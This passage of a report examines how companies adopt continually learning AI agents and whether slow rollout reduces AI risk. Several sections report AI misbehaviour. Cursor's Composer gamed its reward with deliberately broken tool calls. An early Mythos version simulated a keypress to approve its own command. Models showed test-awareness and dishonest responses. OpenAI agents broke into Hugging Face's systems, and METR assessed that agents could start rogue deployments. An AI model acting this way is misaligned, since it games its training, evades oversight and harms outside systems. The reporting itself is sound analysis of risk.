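| What the customer can test | The notes and the agent's work | Each new copy, before using it | Often only the live model |
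| Freezing or going back | Possible if the product keeps old notes | Possible while the old copy remains available | Only if the provider offers it |
| Main causes of lag that remain | Privacy rules, supervision | Testing, approval, training costs | Approval, reluctance to share data |

### Agents that keep notes

In late 2026, several widely sold business products kept notes from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT Business, formerly ChatGPT Team, uses information from earlier conversations in later ones. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, employees can switch memory off for themselves, and a workspace owner can switch it off for everyone. Each person's memories stay in that person's account and cannot be transferred to a colleague, so if forty claims handlers use the product, each may have to teach it the same refund rule.

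ChatGPT Enterprise has finer controls. According to OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*, administrators can set memory separately for different roles, so an insurer could allow it in marketing and forbid it in claims. One setting, "improved memory", is off by default for healthcare and other regulated customers. OpenAI's agreement on handling American patients' data does not cover this feature, so a hospital that turns it on has to keep patients' details out of it. To use the feature with those details, the hospital must wait for a contract that covers it, however quickly it finishes its own testing.

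Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, had the opposite default. Topedia's *New Microsoft 365 Copilot data processing control for Enhanced Personalization* (2025) reports that the Enhanced Personalization setting was on before any Copilot feature used it. Administrators can switch it off for the whole company or for a group. A company that never looked at the setting would presumably have received memory as soon as it was released.

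Switching memory off is a crude way to control it. When the owner of a ChatGPT Business workspace turns it off, OpenAI deletes the members' saved memories, including the useful ones. In Copilot, details drawn from past chats disappear after 30 days. Microsoft also warns that a company's rules for deleting old chats don't apply to Copilot's memories, so a company that deletes chats after three months may still have facts from them in Copilot's memory.

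Companies that build their own agents can get more control. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes notes stored as files, with a log of which agent and session each came from. Developers can export the files or restore an earlier version. They can also make a shared file read-only and let agents write to a separate file for each user. The insurer could then let its agent record a customer's preferences but leave the refund rules to a manager.

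In May 2026 Anthropic added "dreaming" as a research preview, a scheduled process that looks for patterns in an agent's past sessions and reorganises the agent's notes (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). A supervisor has to check both what the agent wrote after each task and how the process has combined old notes.

Notes may not be able to capture everything an agent needs to learn. Dwarkesh Patel compares them to advice passed between saxophone students who each get one attempt at playing. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to one of his earlier essays, argues that a model can read an enormous amount of advice, look up more as needed, and write its own tools.

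The programming system of C3 AI, a business-software company, does not appear in public training data, and models that could only look up information about it passed 11% of the company's coding tests. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that adding agents and tools raised leading models' pass rate to about 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes.

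### Models adapted for one customer

Companies that want more than notes can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that lets customers do this with a few lines of code while the supplier runs the computers.

Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes a more ambitious service, which the company announced that June. The customer supplies documents, examples of its workflows and a way to score the results. The model then practises with simulated versions of the customer's tools, so its mistakes don't affect live systems. Only people who could already see the underlying data can use the resulting model.

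Microsoft says tuning raised the share of tasks completed successfully in its own HR department from 13% to 87%, but it does not say how many tasks it tested. The accounting firm EY planned to give a tuned agent to 75,000 tax professionals. In November, Microsoft was admitting more customers to the service but still called it a private preview.

Microsoft says Frontier Tuning improves with each interaction. Microsoft's other products for adapting agents change only when the customer acts. Copilot Tuning lets administrators choose which employees may tune an agent. The tuning uses a snapshot of the company's documents, and somebody must retrain the agent if the documents change, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

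InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reports that Foundry, Microsoft's service for building agents, uses records of live work and experts' comments to propose changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model. The customer then compares the proposed version with the one in use and decides whether to release it. Brady's *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (2026) says that Foundry's optimizer, which was still in preview in November, never changes a live agent automatically.

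These products help a company produce a new version faster, but that version still has to pass the company's usual tests and approvals. Those tests need to cover more than the task the company wanted to improve. Lorica reports that when Thomson Reuters, which sells information to lawyers and other professionals, first tried a light form of fine-tuning, the models got better at the chosen tasks and worse at others.

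Cost may keep private models out of smaller companies for a while. Patel says a provider can serve a set of weights cheaply only when thousands of requests use it at the same time. He roughly estimates that DeepSeek V3, an openly available Chinese model, runs efficiently with more than 2,400 simultaneous requests, and that a private copy serving one person might need more than 100 times as much computing per answer. A provider can avoid most of this extra cost by sharing the main weights among customers and giving each one a small add-on. However, Thomson Reuters' early attempts with such add-ons were disappointing, so the add-ons may not hold enough of what an agent learns.

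### Pooled learning at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described in unusual detail how it retrained models on its customers' work. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trained the model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. Plushcap's *September 2025 Summaries* (2025) lists the post under that month.

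In a simplified version of the method, the model scores 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and zero for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for making a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's Tab model scores best by offering a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Each round of training needs reactions to the latest version, because reactions to an older one don't show how people will respond to the new one. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the reactions needed for the next step of training. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours.

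The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which the data-science site Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026. They write that Cursor could release an improved copy as often as every five hours, after running automatic tests to check that it had not got worse. In a comparison run on real users, the improved Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

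Training on users' reactions also taught Composer some bad habits. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it lost no points for code it didn't write. Cursor discovered the second habit by monitoring the live product, then changed the scoring.

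Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because they have work to finish. That is true of faults that users notice, but Composer received its feedback within about an hour, so code with a hidden security hole could have earned a good score.

Neither of Cursor's posts mentions a way for customers to stay on one version of a model. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike's customers could not hold back its fastest updates. Programmers using Cursor can at least reject a bad suggestion.

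Coding suits this method because programmers give a lot of feedback quickly. An insurer may wait months to find out whether an agent settled a claim correctly. Jackson and colleagues expect even Composer to get feedback less often as it takes on longer tasks, though each piece of feedback should be more informative about the finished result.

General models could gradually move towards pooled learning. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, describes developers adding a round of training every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data from real work. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo calls the early version a "janky unprincipled solution" that better methods soon replace.

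### Approving a system that keeps changing

When the insurer's managers approve SQL Server 2022, the version the testers examined goes live. An agent that learns every day will have changed many times between the tests and the managers' decision.

If approval takes six weeks and the model changes daily, the approved copy is at least 42 updates old when it goes live. At Composer's fastest pace it would be about 200 updates old. The copy then gets older while reviewers examine its replacement. If they review one copy at a time and start the next as soon as they finish:

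- age when a copy goes live = 42 days
- age when the next copy replaces it = 42 + 42 = 84 days
- average age in use = 63 days

Starting a review every week would keep the live copy between 42 and 49 days old, but the company would have six reviews running at once.

If each year of delay adds $500,000 to the yearly loss, as assumed earlier, an average age of 63 days costs about $86,000 a year. The cost may be close to zero if the agent has mostly been learning the company's preferred tone.

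An insurer could approve a copy of the agent every few months, much as it might use a long-term-support release of a database. Auditors would know exactly which copy the insurer had tested. But the approved copy would not learn while in use, so if the refund limit changed, someone would have to add the new limit to its instructions.

Another option is to approve the learning process and set limits on it. Managers would decide which corrections the agent may learn from, which tests each update must pass, and what the agent may never do. The limits are more reliable if separate software enforces them. For example, a payment system that blocks unsigned refunds above $500 will still block them if the agent forgets the rule. There is a precedent in American law, as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets regulators approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a medical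 device.

Automatic tests will miss some faults, and frequent updates provide more opportunities for that to happen. If each daily update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is:

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%

The insurer could also let updates go live, monitor the agent's work, and restore an earlier copy if the work gets worse. This suits tasks where mistakes show up quickly and do little damage. If the agent stores what it learns as notes, its supervisor may be able to remove a single bad one. Restoring last week's weights also discards everything useful the agent has learned since. If learning is pooled, only the provider can restore the earlier weights.

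Restoring the agent does not recover money it has already paid out. If it handles 200 complaints a day and wrongly refunds 2% of them, a fault that goes unnoticed for ten days produces 40 wrong refunds.

A company can handle updates differently for different work. An insurer might approve a new copy of its claims-paying agent each quarter, but let the agent that drafts internal summaries learn every day, with automatic tests checking it.

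If governments want to check AI providers for safety, Patel would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections to a test before each release, because a model that learns continually has no clear moment when training ends. But a model updated daily would change about 90 times between quarterly inspections, so inspectors would have to examine the provider's training process and records as well as the current model.

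### Whether companies will share what their agents learn

Pooled learning is easier when customers let the provider train on their work, but providers of many business products do not assume they have that permission. OpenAI does not train its models on ChatGPT Business conversations or memories by default. Microsoft promotes Frontier Tuning partly by promising companies that they will keep control of their data and the resulting models.

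In August 2026 Patel predicted that providers would press customers to share more. If real use becomes the main way models improve, he expects providers to subsidise customers who allow training, especially those whose work is difficult and valuable. Providers may also refuse to sell their best models to companies that don't agree.

Providers would have a good reason to reserve their best model for companies that share their work. One insurer's work is a tiny part of the total, so if it refuses to share, the pooled model it uses will be almost as good. But if most companies refuse, the provider has little to learn from. Restricting the best model to contributors would remove the advantage of leaving the sharing to others.

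The condition would be hard to enforce if a rival sold a similar model without it, because banks and hospitals would have strong reasons to choose the rival, even at a higher price. Patel expects companies to resist depending on one provider, but he thinks a model that keeps improving may be too valuable to turn down. He also expects the most widely used model to gain the most experience and extend its lead, which would make it even harder to turn down.

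Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful about how much AI systems can learn in parallel, because companies never write down much of what they know and have to protect private data. A bank can't let its borrowers' details appear in another bank's agent, and an insurer may not want to teach competitors how it detects fraud. Patel himself asks how a provider would stop one customer from planting a hidden fault in a model that everybody uses. Some companies will probably want an answer before they take part.

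These objections apply less to general skills, such as finding an invoice in SAP's software. A provider could pool those skills across companies and keep each company's rules in separate notes or private weights. An agent can also pick up some unwritten knowledge when people correct it. For example, the insurer's manager might first write down her rule about refunds after the agent gets one wrong. The agent will still miss decisions her staff make in conversations it can't access, such as over lunch.

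Pooled learning may also shorten the delay before a provider releases a model. According to Patel, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. If customers' work were the main source of improvement, a competitor that released a weaker model in February would have gained four months of experience that Anthropic did not get.

### Leaving an agent that has learned

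Patel writes that he currently loses nothing by switching AI models, since he can begin a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. Once agents learn on the job, he expects switching providers to be like firing an employee who has months of knowledge about the company and training a replacement from scratch. Providers could then raise their prices.

For many companies, changing models is already harder than Patel suggests. In October 2026, the technology publication VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Almost half, 47%, said their company had replaced the model in a live system during the past year while keeping the surrounding application. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports what those respondents said about the change:

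| Result of replacing the model | Share of respondents whose company did so |
|---|---|
| Took a few weeks or more of extra engineering | 70% |
| Took more than a month | 36% |
| Took almost no effort | 13% |
| Performance fell and the company reworked the application, or the company went back to the old model | 45% |

These figures cover only companies that went ahead, so they leave out any that decided the change would be too difficult. The survey had no question about what needed reworking, but engineers often tailor an application's instructions, tools and tests to one model.

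Training a model on a company's own work adds to the cost of replacing it. PayPal fine-tuned a small model while developing its shopping agent. This made the agent more accurate, but not accurate enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less because, according to its head of AI product, Ren Zhang, fine-tuning takes a specialist team and the company would have to do it again for each new model.

The earlier formula for the cheapest upgrade interval, T = √(2c/g), gives a rough idea of how much longer a company might keep a learning agent. Suppose a replacement costs $20,000 to install and another $50,000 in mistakes and supervision while it learns the company's ways. The old agent also keeps improving, so it falls behind newer ones more slowly. These figures are again illustrative:

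| | Cost of replacement (c) | Growth in the yearly loss per year of delay (g) | Cheapest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that does not learn | $20,000 | $500,000 | 3.4 months |
| Replacement has to learn the job | $70,000 | $500,000 | 6.3 months |
| Old agent also keeps improving | $70,000 | $250,000 | 9.0 months |

If an agent knew a complicated company so well that replacing it cost $400,000, the interval would be about 21 months.

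Leaving an agent's provider can be easier than the comparison with firing an employee suggests. An employee who leaves takes most of her knowledge with her, but a company can keep its agent's notes, the corrections people gave it, and the tests it had to pass. If the notes are stored as files, as Anthropic's are, the company can give them to another provider's model, though that model may not use them as well. It can't transfer the weights, but if its contracts allow, it can train the next model on the same examples. Thomson Reuters now starts with a model that has publicly available weights, which reduces its dependence on any one provider.

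A provider can also make it easier to move to its own next model than to a competitor's, for example by training the new model on the customer's past sessions. A company might then upgrade promptly for years while becoming less and less able to switch providers.

A forecaster therefore needs separate estimates for how long companies will take to switch learning on and how long they will keep an agent that has learned a great deal. Learning may start on the day it becomes available if the setting is on by default, but a hospital may have to wait years for a suitable contract. The hospital can at least then choose from all the agents on sale. By that time, a shop that switched learning on immediately might find it too expensive to leave its first provider, even if a competitor's agent had become better.

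## What slow company rollout would and would not do for AI risk

A hospital that waits years for a suitable contract before letting its AI agents learn also avoids the harm they might have done in those years by learning the wrong things. Delay can therefore protect people even when it is costly for companies, but only from dangers that grow as ordinary companies adopt AI.

### The case that delay protects

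Suppose an AI agent that schedules surgeries has a fault that takes three months to notice. If 5,000 hospitals switch it on in the same week, the fault affects all of them. If 50 hospitals adopt it each month, the fault affects about 150 before anyone finds it, and the other 4,850 can wait for a fix.

The hospitals that have not adopted the agent can also take patients from a hospital where it fails, because their staff still schedule operations by hand. CrowdStrike's customers had little such protection in July 2024, because the company sent the faulty file to all of them at once.

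Slow rollout also gives regulators time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on thin evidence or risk serious harm while they wait for more. Slow rollout eases this dilemma if it produces evidence while the harm is still small.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview is good evidence for starting with a small rollout. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company held a 24-hour safety review before giving its staff an early version on 24 February. The review found no sign of coherent harmful goals, but a few dozen significant incidents followed as staff used the early versions widely. One early version started a second agent and wrote a script that simulated the keypress needed to approve the agent's command. Anthropic adjusted the training several times,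 and the final model behaved much better, though not perfectly. If Anthropic had released the February version to everyone, its customers would have had those incidents instead.

### When early failures are useful warnings

Early use protects later users only if somebody notices the failures, reports them, and fixes the cause before most companies adopt the product. Anthropic could do all of this because it was monitoring its own staff's sessions. Small pilots with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents.

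Small pilots can easily miss rare failures. Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of the early versions' responses, or 1 in 500,000. If the rate were exactly 1 in 500,000, the chance of seeing at least one case would be:

- in 10,000 responses, 1 − (1 − 1/500,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2%
- in 1,000,000 responses, about 86%

If a hundred careful companies each collected 10,000 responses, nearly all of them would see nothing wrong. At least one would probably encounter a problem, but other companies would benefit only if it recognised the problem and reported it.

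People may also notice a warning and misjudge it. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through its network during a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test could continue. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) later reported a separate case, in which OpenAI's agents seized control of a page on a German wiki. OpenAI had not made this public, so outsiders could not learn from it.

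Slow rollout also helps only if early failures resemble later ones. A company that installed SQL Server 2022 in 2026 got a product that others had used for more than three years. A company that first adopts a hosted AI model in 2028 will probably get a 2028 model, which the adopters of 2026 never tried. Their experience will help the company set permissions and organise supervision, but will be weaker evidence of how the new model behaves.

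Agents that learn make this problem worse, because two identical copies may behave differently after a year in different companies. Dwarkesh Patel points out that almost all current safety techniques aim to make a fixed set of weights behave well. He knows of little research on keeping a model safe while its weights constantly change.

Testing before release can't fully replace early experience either. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal workings and found, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, evidence of unstated reasoning about whether the model was being tested.

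### The earliest users

Upgrade statistics mostly describe the typical company or machine, but some dangers depend on the people who use AI first or most. Bengio and colleagues describe adoption as rapid but highly uneven. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week by early 2026. More than half the population used them in some countries, but the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

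AI use can also grow quickly from a small base. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex, its coding agent, grew 137-fold among individual customers and 189-fold within organisations. A survey of typical companies could miss much of that growth.

AI developers usually use a model before any customer can:

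| Model | Use inside the developer | Access for others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months before release | Public release in March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February 2026 | Selected partners from 7 April; Fable 5, a public model of the same class, from 9 June |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before release | Selected organisations in early September 2026, then paying ChatGPT users within days |

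The GPT-4 interval comes from *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), the June date from Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and the Astra schedule from The Next Web (2026).

Using a model early can make its developer more productive. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, as saying that having Astra early had brought some of the company's plans forward by six months. He was promoting a new product, but OpenAI has also published usage figures. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August. Before June, they had run for less time in total than the staff worked. By contrast, the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

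A day of an agent's running time isn't equivalent to a day of a researcher's work. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Still, OpenAI differs so much from an ordinary company that the ordinary company's habits are almost irrelevant to what agents could do inside OpenAI.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it. It expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months. The companies could withdraw from the review without explanation and redact private information,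 so the review was only a limited check on them.

Some people argue, with some justification, that misbehaviour inside a few laboratories should be easier to control than misbehaviour at a million customers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks. It also now requires a model like Astra to pass a behaviour evaluation before staff can use it. But companies mostly set these rules themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal use appeared to be absent, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies have strong incentives to use their best systems privately for work too valuable or risky to expose to outsiders.

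AI companies may also keep their strongest models to themselves. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected a public release. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), people at both companies were debating that option in November. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If a company never released a model, customers could not adopt it, but agents running on it would keep working inside the laboratory.

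Sarma and colleagues identify three main disputes among forecasters of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people: whether current methods can produce such systems, how quickly the systems would then improve, and how quickly AI will spread. Forecasters who expect gradual improvement think each advance will have visible effects before the next major one. But if laboratories progress much faster than others adopt AI, outsiders will see little until a developer decides to release something, and slow diffusion will reduce their warning.

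### How many copies an agent needs to learn a job

Slow rollout might still limit the danger if agents needed wide use to become capable. But if companies ran ten million agents and only 0.1% began learning on the job in the first month, there would already be 10,000 learning copies, even though that share would barely show up in most adoption surveys.

Patel suggested in December 2025 that the first thousand agents working as consultants would each learn a great deal, and the next thousand less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. If he is right and the provider pools the lessons, 10,000 agents could be more than enough to teach a model most of what a job involves.

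Both numbers are illustrations. Patel's thousand is a guess, and the 10,000 copies might be spread across many kinds of job. If there were 200 kinds, each would have only 50 copies. Giving each kind a thousand copies would take 200,000 learning agents, which is still only 2% of ten million.

Patel also wonders whether the benefits might follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in copies brings the same proportional improvement. Suppose each such increase halves the error rate:

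| Learning copies | Errors compared with a single copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 6.3% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.8% |

The first thousand copies would remove seven-eighths of the errors. That might be enough for drafting letters, but a job that allows almost no errors might need millions of copies.

Many more copies would also be needed if the important lessons came from rare events. A thousand agents that each handle 20 tasks a day would take 500 days, on average, to encounter an event that happens once in ten million tasks. A million agents would take half a day. Differences between companies matter too. If each insurer has its own rules and won't share its data, the model can't learn one insurer's rules from a thousand agents at others.

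With a slow rollout, an agent may learn routine work almost as soon, but people will take much longer to discover its rarest faults. An agent that had learned from a few thousand copies of itself could look ready for a hospital before anyone had seen it fail badly.

### Delayed safety fixes

Companies that put off new versions also put off safety improvements. In Anthropic's tests, attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as attempts to misuse the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. If later public models keep that improvement, a customer that stays on Opus 4.6 will have a model that is easier to misuse.

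But a newer model can fail less often and still do more harm. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview took reckless actions unusually rarely, but when it did, the consequences tended to be worse than with less capable models. Suppose that in 100,000 tasks, an old model makes ten destructive mistakes costing $1,000 each, while a new one makes two costing $20,000 each. The old model does $10,000 of damage and the new one $40,000. Anthropic urged its partners not to use Mythos Preview where mistakes could cause harm that was hard to reverse. A hospital might reasonably start using a new model to write letters at once but not let it control drug pumps.

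Some fixes don't require a new model. Versions of Mythos Preview occasionally shared confidential information with Anthropic's staff through web pages that outsiders could open, so the company added filters around the model. A provider can apply such a filter to every customer of a hosted service on the same day, but a company running downloaded weights has to install the filter itself.

When companies are slow to patch ordinary software, an attacker with a capable model also has longer to exploit its flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other programs in about a month, and that 99% of them still needed attention. Anthropic had not yet reported how many it had confirmed.

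### Which risks slow rollout reduces

| Risk | Does slow rollout by companies help? | What else matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in critical systems | Yes, often considerably | Reporting failures and correcting them before wider use |
| Job disruption | Yes, by giving people time | Whether early adopters take business from other firms |
| Misuse by customers | Very little | Who can get access, and how quickly victims fix their software |
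| Misbehaviour inside an AI developer | Hardly at all | Internal monitoring, security and outside inspection |

Slow rollout is most useful against accidents, because a fault in an agent that controls a power station can do little physical harm at stations that don't use it. This protection disappears if every station adopts the agent before the fault emerges, or if a supplier updates the agent at every station at once.

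For misuse, access rules matter far more than how quickly the average company adopts AI, because a criminal needs only one account and no approval from a change board. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that only vetted organisations can use. Anthropic offers the same underlying model more widely as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. If those safeguards fail, slow adoption by hospitals and banks won't stop a determined attacker.

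Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can adjust workforce policy in response to changes they observe, such as job losses. Slow rollout makes that easier because it gives workers longer to retrain. But early employment figures may be falsely reassuring. Under the "productivity J-curve" hypothesis that Sarma and colleagues describe, a technology's effects appear only after years of supporting investment, as they did when factories adopted electricity. If companies complete that investment at about the same time, employment could change sharply within a few years after a decade of little change.

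People can also lose their jobs at companies that never adopt AI. If one insurer automates its claims department and cuts its prices, a rival that has never used an AI agent may have to lay off clerks.
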